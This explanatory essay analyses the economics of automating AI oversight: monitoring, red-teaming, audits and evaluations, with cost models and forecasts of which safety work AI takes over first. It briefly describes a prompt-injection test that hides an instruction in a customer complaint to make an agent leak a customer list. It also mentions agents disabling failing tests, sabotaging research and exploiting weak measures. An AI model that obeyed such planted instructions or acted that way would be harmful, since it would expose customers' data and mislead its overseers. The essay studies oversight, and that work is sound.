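# Which AI oversight and auditing tasks will be cheap enough to automate first

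## What makes an oversight task cheap enough to automate

AI oversight means checking whether an AI system or its output is safe and correct. AI developers do most of this work, and outside examiners such as government institutes and specialist firms do the rest. Much of it consists of reading records of what a system did, code it wrote, its answers to test questions, and the documents in which its developer vouches for its safety. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read all of these, and developers already use them for part of the work.

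Automating a task does not always save money, because somebody has to build and test the system, pay for the computing, check the results, and bear the losses from mistakes. A task is *technically feasible* to automate when an AI system can do it to the required standard, whatever the cost. It is *cost-effective* to automate when the total cost, including the cost of errors, is lower with AI than with a person. Economists drew this distinction while studying jobs in shops, factories and hospitals, and their method applies to oversight with some adjustment.

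### Five oversight tasks

Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent, a language model that can operate a computer on its own, maintain the software behind its website. *Monitoring* is watching the agent while it works. Each job leaves a transcript of every message and command, and a person or a second model reads it for signs of trouble, such as the agent switching off a failing test instead of fixing the fault. *Code review* is reading a proposed change to the software, called a pull request, before it goes live. A reviewer might notice that the agent's new login page stores customers' passwords unencrypted.

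*Red-teaming* is attacking a system to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does. A tester could hide an instruction in a customer complaint, telling the agent to send the customer list to an outside address, and see whether the agent obeys. In an *audit*, someone, usually from outside the team that built the system, checks whether it works as it should and whether its developer's claims about it are true. If the shop says its agent never opens payment records, an auditor might ask for the access logs and check a sample. In a behavioural audit, the investigator talks to the model in many invented situations and looks for unwanted behaviour.

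*Evaluation* means giving a system prescribed tasks and scoring the results. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) took 220 work assignments from 44 occupations and asked experts to compare unlabeled results from models and experienced professionals. Each comparison took an expert more than an hour on average. The team also trained an AI grader to make the same comparisons. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. The grader was faster and cheaper than the experts, but the team did not consider it a full substitute for them.

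Any overseer can make two kinds of mistakes. A *miss* is a real problem the overseer doesn't flag, and a *false alarm* is a flag where there is no problem. Someone has to spend time looking into each false alarm. A miss may do no harm for months and then a great deal, and in the meantime nobody knows it happened.

### Why exposure is a poor guide to adoption

Economists who study automation treat a job as a bundle of tasks and ask whether a person or a machine should do each one. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to a 2003 paper by Autor, Levy and Murnane, which built on work by Zeira from 1998. The approach usually uses O\*NET, a database in which the US Department of Labor describes about 1,000 occupations and nearly 19,000 tasks. It suits oversight well because costs are best compared for a task such as reading one transcript,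 and a whole job such as safety researcher is too broad.

Much of the research on AI and jobs measures *exposure*, an estimate of how far AI could in principle do or speed up a task. In the best-known scheme, which Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023, a task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least double the speed of the work, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. In 2026, Massenkoff and McCrory at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, compared these scores with records of what people used Claude for at work. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, while actual use of Claude covered 33%.

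Part of that gap comes from how Massenkoff and McCrory counted. They looked only at one company's models and gave half weight to uses in which a person and the model worked together. But some of the gap is real, and they say its likely causes include legal constraints, the need for particular software and the need for a human to verify the result. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory had never observed Claude doing it.

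Exposure has some predictive value. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) used a 2024 survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries and found that 1.5% of workers in the least exposed fifth of jobs used generative AI at work, compared with nearly a quarter in the most exposed fifth. Likewise, 97% of the tasks Massenkoff and McCrory observed were ones Eloundou and colleagues had rated as feasible. Exposure is therefore a fair guide to where AI can be used, but a much weaker guide to whether it is used. About three in four workers in Henseke's most exposed group did not use the technology, and in Romania and Portugal exposure made almost no difference to uptake. Using AI at work is also a much weaker condition than handing a task over to it.

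*Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) cites a systematic review in which different methods of measuring exposure often led to contradictory conclusions. *AI and jobs* (2025) raises the more basic objection that exposure scores leave out the relative cost of people and machines, as well as local law, ethics and habits. They also treat current ways of working as fixed, although automation tends to change them. An exposure score for transcript reading would show that a language model can read transcripts, but not what it would cost to rely on its readings.

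### From exposure to cost

Svanberg, Li and colleagues added costs to the calculation in *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024). They studied computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, because its costs were the best understood at the time. They identified 414 O\*NET tasks in non-farm US businesses that a vision system could in principle do, such as checking goods on an assembly line and reading medical scans.

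Their model has three stages. They first asked workers who knew each task how accurate a replacement would have to be. They then estimated the cost of building and running a system that accurate. Last, they compared that cost with the pay of the people doing the task in firms of different sizes, and counted the task as worth automating only where the system was cheaper. In the standard case, they put engineering at $1,765,000 up front and $242,840 a year for maintenance, with data, training and computing as additional costs. They assumed that a system would last five years.

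Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a small bakery. Checking whether ingredients have spoiled makes up about 6% of a baker's work. With five bakers earning $48,000 each, a system that took over the checking would save about $14,000 a year, far less than such a system costs. The same system might be worth buying for a big industrial bakery, which could spread the engineering cost over much more work. They call the point at which the average cost of the machine equals that of the worker the *minimum viable scale*.

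At the prices of the time, tasks worth automating accounted for only 23% of the pay for vision tasks. That share moved surprisingly little when Svanberg and colleagues changed their assumptions. If data and computing were free and a small engineering team could do the rest for $165,000 plus $122,840 a year, it rose to 49%. Sharing made a larger difference. If one system could do every instance of a task across the US economy, the share rose to 88%, although the researchers doubted that anyone could bring so many firms onto one platform soon.

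*The last mile problem in AI*, a later Brookings article by members of the team, reports that 80% of computer-vision tasks are technically feasible to automate and that 23% are both feasible and cost-effective. The 80% is a share of tasks, and the article does not explain how it was calculated. The 23% is a share of the pay for those tasks, so tasks on which employers spend more count for more. Because the two percentages have different bases, subtracting one from the other gives a number that has no clear meaning.

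| Figure | What it is a share of | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 80% technically feasible | Computer-vision tasks | Brookings |
| 23% worth automating | Pay for computer-vision tasks | Svanberg and colleagues |
| 0.4% worth automating | All pay in US non-farm businesses, of which vision tasks make up 1.6% | Svanberg and colleagues |
| 36% with at least one exposed vision task | Jobs in US non-farm businesses | Svanberg and colleagues |
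| 8% with at least one vision task worth automating | Jobs in US non-farm businesses | Svanberg and colleagues |

It is easy to confuse shares of all jobs with shares of jobs that include a vision task. Stackpole, in *Automation may be possible — but when will businesses want to do it?*, a summary for the MIT Sloan School of Management, reports that cost and technical barriers could leave about three-quarters of jobs unchanged in the near term. That is roughly right for jobs that include a vision task, but the table implies 92% for all jobs.

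The 23% figure should not be applied to AI oversight, because it describes image systems at 2022 and 2023 prices, each of which had to be trained for its task. Svanberg and colleagues noted that language models transfer to new settings more easily than vision models do, and an overseer built on a language model may need no special training. Most of its set-up cost comes from writing the criteria, connecting the model to the records and testing it on cases with known answers.

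Svanberg and colleagues assumed a machine exactly as accurate as the worker, so errors did not affect their comparison, and their cost formula leaves out the checking of individual results. Those omissions are reasonable for a machine that spots bad flour, but they matter a great deal for one that has to spot a dangerous AI system.

### When automating part of a task is cheapest

Svanberg and colleagues treated automation as a yes-or-no choice. Li and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, let the firm choose how much of a task to automate. They start from the premise that the more accurate a system already is, the more it costs to improve its accuracy further. AI systems improve predictably with more data, more training and larger models, but each further increase improves them less than the one before.

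These estimates come from a curve fitted to the results of training image classifiers in 80 configurations. For a simple task with two possible answers, the curve implies that a small system would save about 80% of the human labour. A system with four times the data, five times the training steps and a model twenty times as large would save about 91%. In the accompanying cost formula, training compute grows with model size multiplied by training steps, so the extra 11 percentage points take roughly a hundred times the compute. The larger system helps more on harder tasks. With 500 possible answers, the small system would save 35% and the larger one 75%.

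In simplified notation, the firm picks the accuracy *a* that makes this total as small as possible:

W × (1 − δ × r(a)) + K(a)

Here W is the wage bill for the task and δ is the part of the task that AI could do. At accuracy a, r(a) is the share of labour saved within that part, and K(a) is the cost of the AI system. The firm should keep buying accuracy as long as the next improvement cuts the wage bill by more than it raises K. If that stops being true before r reaches 1, partial automation is cheapest, and people do the rest. If K is larger than the saving at every level of accuracy, the firm should not automate.

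Li and colleagues give the example of a radiology AI that could separate normal scans from abnormal ones, or cut a long list of possible findings down to a few, and leave the fine distinctions to the radiologist. Similarly, an oversight monitor can clear the plainly harmless transcripts and pass the doubtful ones to a person or a more expensive model, which is called escalation.

For firms that build their own systems, Li and colleagues find that 10.8% of the pay for vision tasks is worth saving through automation, 8.4% through partial automation and 2.4% through full automation. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 23% from Svanberg and colleagues, who counted all the pay for every task worth automating. Li and colleagues count only the labour that the system saves within the visual part of the task.

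They conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest outcome in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation. In their figures, however, this depends heavily on scale. When a single system serves the whole economy, 99.6% of the pay becomes worth automating, 95.8% by full automation. One would therefore expect a laboratory that builds a monitor for its own use to automate only part of the process. A supplier selling the same monitor to every laboratory could afford to make it much more accurate.

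In their model, Li and colleagues also assume that when AI has removed 80% of the uncertainty in a task, a person needs only 20% of the time to finish it. This assumption fits oversight less well than radiology, because a reviewer who receives a flagged transcript may have to read it from the beginning to understand the flag. In that case, almost all of the saving comes from the transcripts that no person opens, and its value depends on how accurately the monitor clears them.

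### The cost rule

The considerations so far fit into one inequality. It pays to automate an oversight task when

F/N + c + v + eL < h + gL

The left side is the cost of one item of work when AI does it. F is the one-off cost of building, adapting and testing the system, and N is the number of times the system does the task. For each item, c is the cost of computing and v is the cost of checking that the automated result is right. The right side is the cost of one item when a person does it, and h is that cost before errors are counted. The rates at which errors by the AI and by the person go undetected are e and g, and L is the loss from one such error.

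The term F/N expresses the idea of minimum viable scale. N should count only the repetitions before someone must rebuild the system, which can be far fewer than the total number of times the task will come up. Svanberg and colleagues allowed five years before a rebuild, but an automated monitor may need retesting each time the developer replaces the model it watches.

A developer can lower e by checking more, but this raises v, and deciding how much checking is worthwhile is a separate problem. Some economists expect a shortage of people able to check to become the main limit on automation. If work that fails its check goes back to a person, v should include the cost of redoing it. If a colleague normally reviews the person's work, h should include the cost of that review.

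Patwardhan and colleagues published a calculation of nearly this form. An expert's time to complete one of their assignments cost $361 on average, while the computing for GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, cost less than a dollar, which made the model 474 times cheaper. But an expert also had to review the result, at a cost of $86, and graders preferred GPT-5's work to the professional's only 39% of the time. The calculation assumes that the expert does the assignment in the other 61% of cases, which adds about $220 on average. The total is about $307, so trying the model first is 1.18 times cheaper than having the expert do every assignment.

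GPT-5 dates from 2025, and a better model would need fewer redos, but the $86 would remain. Even if every result were good enough, the saving could not be much more than a factor of four. Patwardhan and colleagues left out the cost of reviewing the professional's work, which makes the model look worse than it should. They also left out catastrophic mistakes, which makes it look better than it should. Leaving those out may be tolerable for office work, but preventing them is the reason for doing oversight.

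### Two invented cases

The figures in the table below are made up to illustrate the rule. Both cases assume that the AI and the human make undetected errors equally often, so eL and gL cancel out. The *threat model* in the second case is a document that describes who might attack or misuse a system, how they might do it, and what obstacles they would face.

| | Reading one transcript | Writing one threat model |
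|---|---|---|
| Human cost (h) | $10 | $12,000 |
| Running cost (c) | $0.05 | $100 |
| Checking cost (v) | $1 | $6,000 |
| Saving per item (h − c − v) | $8.95 | $5,900 |
| Set-up cost (F) | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Items needed to break even (F divided by the saving) | about 22,350 | 34 |

The set-up cost of $200,000 is close to the $165,000 that Svanberg and colleagues allowed for a small engineering team working with a ready-made model. Automation saves much less per transcript than per threat model, so it takes far more transcripts to recover that cost, but companies also produce far more of them. A company whose agent completes a thousand jobs a day would break even in a little over three weeks, while one that writes ten threat models a year would need more than three years, and by then its system may be out of date.

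Cheaper computing hardly changes either result. If running the AI cost nothing, the transcript reader would break even after about 22,200 items instead of 22,350, and the threat-model writer would still break even after 34. Cheaper checking makes more difference, at least for the threat models, where cutting the cost of the check from $6,000 to $3,000 would lower the break-even point to 23 documents.

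Assuming equal error rates is generous to the AI reader, and a small difference can eliminate the saving. Suppose the AI reader misses one more problem per thousand transcripts than the person would, and each miss costs $5,000. That cuts the average saving per transcript by $5 and raises the break-even point from about 22,350 transcripts to about 50,600. At $8,950 per miss, the saving is gone and automation doesn't break even at any volume. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calls the equivalent figure for AI-assisted work the break-even defect cost.

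Losses from a failure of AI oversight could be much larger than that. If each miss lost $10 million, the AI reader would lose its whole advantage by missing one more problem than the person in every 1.1 million transcripts. No ordinary test could detect a difference that small, yet the decision to automate would depend on it. High stakes are not in themselves a reason against automation, since L appears on both sides of the rule, and an AI reader that missed slightly fewer problems than a person would be worth a great deal.

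For threat models, the table assumes that checking costs half as much as writing, which may be optimistic. A threat model usually fails by leaving something out, so a checker has to think through the possible attacks again to see whether one is missing. If that takes as long as writing the document, v rises to $12,000. The automated version then costs $12,100 per document before any set-up cost, compared with $12,000 for the human one, so it would lose money however many documents the company produced. Skipping the check would lower the apparent break-even point to 17 documents, but the company would then have no grounds for assuming that the AI's errors are as rare as a person's, and the calculation depends on that assumption.

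## The view that structured, easily scored tasks go first

Several researchers have predicted the order in which AI will take over safety work, based on the nature of the work rather than its cost. They expect AI to first take over tasks that people already know how to do and whose results are easy to judge. On this view, AI will take over running tests and attacks early, but not deciding what to test for until late.

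Hiding an instruction in a complaint to the online shop is a red-teaming task that suits AI well. The attack has worked if the customer list arrives at the outside address, which a short program can detect. An AI system could try thousands of wordings overnight and keep the ones that succeed. A threat model can't be checked this way, because its usual fault is leaving something out.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, explains why the signal matters. (Alignment research is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.) Developers can train an AI system directly on a score or, without such training, try different versions and keep whatever works better. Both are much harder when they can't tell good work from bad. The cost rule also favors structured, easily scored tasks. An automatic score can bring the checking cost close to zero, and a settled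 procedure lowers the set-up cost because nobody has to work out what the system should do.

### Automating a procedure and automating research

Hobbhahn (2025), in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, separates *pipeline automation* from *research automation*. In pipeline automation, AI carries out a procedure that people have designed, with small adaptations to the circumstances. In research automation, AI does the research itself, including coming up with ideas for what to try. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. In April 2025 he thought that developers could already automate many safety pipelines, but he was much more sceptical that the models of the time could automate research.

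He expects developers to start with simple procedures and gradually add more of what human experts know. AI agents would then build large parts of new techniques while people did most of the conceptual work. Eventually the agents would also do the narrow conceptual work that the pipeline needs, and people would steer and verify. The pace would vary by field, because human procedures are much more sophisticated in some fields than in others.

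Hobbhahn's first example is evaluations. In 2022 Anthropic published a method for having language models write large sets of test questions, and by 2025 this was normal practice for simple tests. Hobbhahn expects models to go on to build complex simulated environments in which an agent has to act, and then expects agents to build and improve such tests around the clock. People would still decide which dangers the tests should cover until his last stage, when the agents would take over this threat modelling as well.

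Hobbhahn considers building evaluations a much narrower skill than AI research in general, and easier to reduce to rules. A specialised system might therefore master it at least one model generation before AI can automate AI research. A system can write tests of what a model tends to do even if it is less capable than that model. Tests of what a model is able to do are harder to write, since they may need problems that the best current systems cannot solve. He thinks it may be possible to build such problems so that a program can still verify the answers.

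He makes a similar case for red-teaming, a narrow, structured task with a clear objective. Thousands of agents could attack a model in parallel and learn its weaknesses, using methods that people devised. Inventing completely new methods would come later.

Hobbhahn's argument about monitoring is slightly different. Developers can improve a monitor by changing many small things, such as its instructions, its training data or the number of models that examine each case. An AI system can work through these variations without deep insight if it can measure their effect. Hobbhahn therefore wants test environments in which the agent's task is complicated but a program can easily check afterwards whether the agent misbehaved, for instance by searching a file for a particular string. The program can then count the monitor's misses and false alarms. He also warns that researchers too often test monitors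 in narrow settings that favour the defender, so a good score may mean little in real use.

Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, includes both easy and hard tasks. AI can label a model's internal features or rerun a known method with different settings. Hobbhahn thinks devising a new approach would be much harder to automate than a typical project in capabilities research, which aims to make AI more powerful. One reason is that researchers have struggled for years to work out how to evaluate new approaches.

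Hobbhahn advises safety researchers to build pipelines now, so that they can plug in each new model on the day it arrives. If that works, it also lowers costs, because the owner of a monitoring system can spread most of the set-up cost over several years of use and pay again only for retesting when the model changes.

### Three ways of judging results

Carlsmith ranks work by how easily people can judge the results. What he calls "number go up" work is the easiest, because a clear measure shows whether something has improved. Ordinary empirical science is harder, because researchers have to decide whether an experiment was well designed and what its result means, and they can't settle those questions with a single number. They can, however, run further experiments to test the predictions of rival interpretations. Conceptual work, such as philosophy, futurism and some political debates, is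 the hardest, because people can only think about it and argue.

He bases this ordering on the historical record. Scientists who can run experiments or check proofs have made much progress that experts agree on, while disagreements in philosophy and futurism tend to persist. He sees the same pattern within the sciences, where work in neuroscience and economics is harder to evaluate because neuroscientists have limited experimental access to the brain and economists often cannot run controlled experiments.

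Applied to oversight, Carlsmith's ordering separates tasks that often appear in the same project. Counting how often an attack succeeds is number-go-up work. Finding out whether a model's odd answers in a behavioural audit reflect a general tendency is closer to empirical science, since the investigator can form a hypothesis and test it in new conversations. Carlsmith counts threat models and safety cases, which are a developer's structured arguments that a system is safe enough, as conceptual work.

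Tasks that are hard to score can become easier to score. Researchers could at first only argue about whether models might feign good behaviour during training, but as models improved, researchers could test some of those ideas. Carlsmith also expects automated empirical research to help with conceptual work, because AI could run many experiments on methods for judging difficult arguments.

He accepts that conceptual work may not come last, because it does not have to wait for real-world experiments, and in 2025 he already found leading models better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. He worries that people may be unable to tell whether the results are good. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) share this concern. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they argue that alignment research includes many tasks without clear criteria, and that automating it could produce convincing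 but badly misleading safety assessments even if the AI is not trying to deceive anyone.

### A forecast for ten research areas

The most detailed version of this view is a forecast posted in January 2026 on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. In *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, Wehner (2026) predicted the order in which AI would make ten areas of AI research ten times faster, but gave no dates. Five of the areas concern safety and five concern capabilities. A tenfold speed-up does not require full automation.

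Wehner, a governance researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores for areas better suited to automation. He first skimmed papers from each area and read AI-generated reports on its daily work. For two factors he also made rough measurements, counting papers on Google Scholar to judge how much training data an area offers and having a small Claude model rate ten papers per area for how much insight they required. He then asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to score the areas too, and took a weighted average in which his own scores counted for five-eighths and the models' for three-eighths. The exercise took him about a week.

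The table shows the results for the safety areas. The last column shows them recalculated without "compute versus labour", one of the seven factors.

| Research area | What it covers | Mark for feedback quality | Wehner's score | Score without "compute versus labour" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Testing whether a model could, for example, help to build a weapon | 3.62 | 5.93 | 5.23 |
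| AI control | Preventing harm from a model even if it works against its developers, for example by monitoring it | 4.38 | 5.78 | 4.82 |
| Interpretability | Studying what goes on inside a model | 3.88 | 5.53 | 4.57 |
| Scalable oversight | Helping people to judge AI work that they could not judge unaided | 3.88 | 4.76 | 3.94 |
| Alignment theory | Studying in the abstract what would make an AI system's goals safe | 1.38 | 4.04 | 1.60 |
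| Average of the five safety areas | | 3.43 | 5.21 | 4.03 |
| Average of the five capabilities areas | | 7.50 | 6.45 | 7.27 |

Each score is a weighted average. The calculation for dangerous-capability evaluations runs as follows.

| Factor | Weight | Mark | Weight × mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length (short tasks score high) | 1.0 | 7.62 | 7.62 |
| Insight versus engineering (routine engineering scores high) | 1.5 | 7.56 | 11.34 |
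| Data availability | 0.2 | 4.12 | 0.82 |
| Feedback quality | 2.5 | 3.62 | 9.05 |
| Compute versus labour (areas short of labour score high) | 2.5 | 7.62 | 19.05 |
| Scheming risk (low risk scores high) | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Companies' economic incentive | 0.5 | 5.38 | 2.69 |
| Total | 8.6 | | 50.97 |

Dividing 50.97 by the total weight of 8.6 gives 5.93. *Scheming* here means an AI system secretly working against its developers, for example by sabotaging research it is meant to assist. Wehner expects scheming to affect safety research far more than capabilities research.

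The compute-versus-labour factor contributes more to this score than any other. An area scores high if more workers would speed it up and low if a shortage of computing holds it back. Alignment theory needs so little computing that it received the maximum of 10, and this factor accounts for 72% of its total. The factor suits Wehner's question about how fast whole fields will move. It is less relevant to choosing which tasks to hand to AI, since an AI system can take over writing a test even if a lack of computing then delays running it.

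Without that factor, the weights add up to 6.1 and the evaluations score becomes 31.92 divided by 6.1, or 5.23. The other scores also fall, but the order of the five safety areas stays the same. Alignment theory drops much further behind, and capabilities research's lead over safety research grows from about 1.2 points to 3.2.

### Why evaluations lead with a low mark for feedback

Wehner attributes the lead of capabilities research mainly to clearer feedback and greater reliance on engineering. But within safety research, feedback quality is only weakly linked to rank. If the order depended on feedback quality alone, AI control would come first and dangerous-capability evaluations fourth out of five. Evaluations rank first instead because their tasks are short and consist largely of routine engineering. AI control would overtake them only if the weight on feedback quality rose from 2.5 to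 about 4.2.

The forecast is therefore better evidence that structured tasks will be automated first than that easily checked tasks will. A plausible explanation for the low mark is that running an evaluation produces a number, but no number shows that the evaluation measures the intended danger. A model might fail a test of hacking skill because the test was badly built, and the score alone would not reveal that.

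*Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?* (2026) gives a rival ranking. It rated ten safety fields on feedback quality and economic incentive to predict which would first run with few or no people involved. Evaluations came sixth, with two points out of five for feedback, partly because designing them takes new ideas that models do not produce well. Interpretability had a higher combined score than scalable oversight, but scalable oversight came first because the author expected companies to need it to automate everything else. Wehner had placed it fourth among his five safety areas. Both rankings put theoretical work at or near the bottom.

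One reader of Wehner's forecast suggested that a large quantity of mediocre work is useful in some areas, which might help to explain why evaluations and AI control rank high. Researchers testing a monitor can learn from thousands of examples of sabotage even if most would fool only an amateur, whereas mediocre ideas for training a model may be useless however many there are. Wehner agreed that this favours AI control and dangerous-capability evaluations. Such work also needs less checking, because nobody has to establish that each example is good.

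### Objections

Wehner's scores are subjective, and he describes his conclusions as sensitive to the weights. The top of the order is fragile, since lowering the evaluations score for routine engineering from 7.56 to 6.7 would put AI control first. The gap between these two areas and alignment theory is much larger, and it remains when the factor with the joint highest weight is removed. A reader can reasonably rely on the forecast for that gap, but not for the order of the top three.

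Wehner drew on both Hobbhahn and Carlsmith when he chose his factors, so his forecast is not independent support for them either. He also used *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, a 2024 study by the research organisation Epoch AI. The researchers interviewed broadly expected AI to take over the work of implementing experiments before that of forming hypotheses. This is separate evidence for the same general order, although it also consists of expectations.

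Another problem is that Wehner scored whole research areas, while a developer hands over individual tasks. "Evaluations" includes writing a thousand test questions, running them, deciding which dangers matter and judging whether the results justify releasing a model. An average over such different tasks may describe none of them. Wehner accepts this point and proposes interviewing researchers about their daily work. In his one trial interview, he learned that it was better to ask about a recent project than to ask for ratings on an abstract scale from 1 to 10, the kind of scale his forecast uses. Averaging over different tasks is less of a problem in Hobbhahn's account, because he divides each field into stages and puts threat modelling last even within evaluations.

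Some critics doubt that there will be an order. A commenter on the rival ranking argued that all the fields will be automated together, because models already have the technical knowledge for each and lack only a general ability to explore open questions. The author replied that models will learn some research skills, such as implementation and reviewing, before others, and that fields which mostly need those skills will go first. Wehner also allows for nearly simultaneous progress. If that happens, capability will not determine the order, and differences in cost will matter more.

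A commenter on Wehner's forecast raised a more technical objection to the comparison with capabilities research, pointing out that testing AI on long tasks is slow. Once a model succeeds at most tasks that take a week, researchers must either wait a long time to learn whether a new version is better or find a quicker test that predicts performance on long tasks. Feedback in much of capabilities research would then get worse as models improve. The commenter argued that many safety experiments can still use tasks that take minutes or hours.

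Wehner was willing to defer to the commenter on task length, but the objection is not enough to reverse his result. The commenter exempted two of the five capabilities areas, training efficiency and pre-training, because researchers there have quick measures of progress. The averages would be equal only if feedback marks in the other three fell by about seven points each, which would put all three below the minimum of 1. The objection still matters for oversight, because an evaluation of whether an agent can carry out a week-long cyberattack may have a clear score and still be slow and expensive to run.

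Cirstea rejects the comparison altogether, arguing that published results in automated safety research are already stronger than those in automated capabilities research. The examples include experiments with automated alignment researchers and an AI-run search for new attacks on language models. These count against Wehner's ranking of safety behind capabilities, but both had measurable goals, so they fit the broader view that AI takes over easily scored work first.

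For a decision about oversight, the most serious gap is that none of these authors compares the price of AI with the price of a person. The closest Wehner comes is a factor for companies' economic incentive, which has a weight of 0.5 out of 8.6. A short, routine, easily scored task can still come up too rarely to repay the cost of automating it.

Hobbhahn does suggest a budget, though for a research project rather than a finished product. He imagines a small organisation spending $2.5 million to automate one safety idea, with $1 million for staff, $1.1 million for computing in experiments and $400,000 for a final series of runs. Each run in that series would cost twice as much as the last, up to $200,000, and the funder would pay for larger ones only if more computing had reliably improved results. At the invented saving of $8.95 per transcript used earlier, a monitor would have to read about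 279,000 transcripts to recover the $2.5 million. An agent that completes a thousand jobs a day would produce that many in about nine months. If the project instead automated threat models, saving $5,900 each, a company writing ten a year would need more than 40 years to recover the money.

Defenders of the view can reply that the properties they emphasise also tend to lower costs. Short tasks usually come up often, settled procedures are cheaper to build into software, and automatic scoring replaces paid reviewers. This is reasonable, but it holds only if the score measures what the overseer needs to know. Hobbhahn himself expects AI systems to exploit weak measures, and wants researchers to set aside resources to find out how. That work costs money even when the scoring is fully automated.

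## The view that human checking sets the limit

When an automatic score leaves out something important, somebody has to check that part. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this checking will limit what firms can safely automate, however capable AI becomes. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) Their model covers the whole economy, not just AI oversight. In terms of the cost rule, they expect the running cost c to fall towards zero, the checking cost v to stay high, and many firms to skip the check as a result.

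### Two costs and four kinds of work

The model compares two costs for every task. In simplified form:

cost to automate = difficulty ÷ (computing power × knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's pay × time until errors show ÷ expert's experience

A task is difficult in this sense when the right answer depends on many things that are costly to measure. Knowledge includes public research and a firm's private data. Computing power and knowledge keep growing, so the first cost keeps falling.

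The second cost depends on people, and it rises with the time they must wait to learn whether the work was good. A programmer learns within milliseconds that code doesn't compile, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was a good bet. Catalini and colleagues multiply the cost by this delay because whoever approves the work remains responsible for it until the outcome is known, even if reading it took only an hour. Experience lowers the cost, since an expert can often foresee a failure without waiting for it, but experts also charge more. If one checker is twice as experienced as another and earns three times as much, the more experienced checker costs 50% more per result under the formula.

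A firm automates a task when automation costs less than paying a person to do it. It can afford to verify the result when verification costs no more than its *verification budget*, the most it will pay to know that the result is right. These two thresholds divide all work into four zones. Catalini and colleagues do not sort oversight tasks into these zones, but examples are easy to find.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
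|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | *Safe Industrial Zone*: trying thousands of known attacks and letting a program count the successes | *Runaway Risk Zone*: writing a threat model that may have left something out |
| Expensive to automate | *Human Artisan Zone*: inventing a new kind of attack, which is easy to demonstrate once it works | *Pure Tacit Zone*: deciding which dangers matter most |

The *measurability gap* is the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that are affordable to verify. It is a rough measure because it can understate the share of tasks in the Runaway Risk Zone. Suppose AI can do six of ten tasks cheaply and experts can afford to check five, but only three tasks are in both groups. The gap is then one task in ten, but three are in the Runaway Risk Zone. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this problem and use the gap only as an indicator of pressure.

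Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to widen. More computing makes more tasks cheap to automate, while experienced checkers become scarcer because people learn to check work by first doing it, and AI is taking over the junior jobs. They cite a study in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones. The remaining experts' corrections can also become training data that helps AI replace them.

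In the simplest version of the model, experience is proportional to the time people spend on routine work and deliberate practice. If an AI monitor took over 80% of the transcript reading at a lab and no practice replaced it, the staff's experience would eventually fall by 80%. At the same pay, checking would then cost five times as much. Real skills probably don't decline in exact proportion to practice, but people who have never read transcripts will struggle to judge whether a monitor has read them well.

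### Why firms use work that nobody has checked

Catalini and colleagues argue that firms will automate tasks in the Runaway Risk Zone even before checking becomes affordable. The firm gets the savings immediately, while any loss from an undetected error comes later, and much of it falls on customers, business partners and the public. A firm that looks only at its own profit therefore weighs the cost of checking against only its own share of the expected loss.

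Suppose checking a result costs a firm $1 and prevents an average of $2 in losses, so the check is worth making overall. If the firm would bear only 20% of those losses, the check saves it just 40 cents. By skipping the check, the firm gains 60 cents and everyone else loses $1.60. The firm has a reason to check only if it would bear at least half of the losses.

Competition makes this worse. A firm that checks its work has higher costs and releases later than one that doesn't, and buyers who can't tell the difference won't pay extra. Checking also produces tools and lessons that help other firms, and the firm can't charge for those either. In an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, Murray writes that people are finding it harder to review all the code AI produces, and that the code often ships anyway.

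In the formal version, the firm chooses how much to spend on checking so as to minimise

spending on checking + ℓ × (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × A

Here A is the amount of work AI does, and s is the share of it that people verify, which rises with spending on checking. τ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the AI's work matches what people intended. Multiplying the last three terms gives the amount of work that is both unchecked and wrong. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Trojan Horse" externality, because the work looks good when it arrives and much of its cost falls on outsiders. The firm itself pays ℓ for each unit. If ℓ is zero, the firm has no reason to spend money on checking. Liability laws and insurance premiums raise ℓ.

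Suppose an agent does 1,000 jobs a day, people verify 80% of them, and 5% of the unverified jobs go wrong. Ten bad jobs get through each day. If ten is the most the firm should accept, it has to stay at 1,000 jobs until it can verify a larger share. Verifying 90% would let it run 2,000. Catalini and colleagues recommend a cap of this kind. In their model, human checking limits how much AI work a firm can use safely, but the firm may use more than that.

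The formula also implies that a firm spends more on checking as its volume grows, provided ℓ is above zero, so growth alone does not lead to neglect. One of the paper's examples, Zillow, fits the incentive argument badly. The US property company closed its home-buying business in 2021 after its pricing algorithm overvalued houses. It had bought the houses and took losses on them itself, so it had a strong reason to check. Some firms fail to check because they don't know anything is wrong, and liability alone would not fix that.

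A developer bears the loss if its AI agent sabotages the developer's experiments, but if the agent breaks into a stranger's computers, the stranger bears the loss unless the law shifts it back to the developer. If the argument is right, developers will therefore guard better against harm to themselves than against harm to others.

### When the product is itself a check

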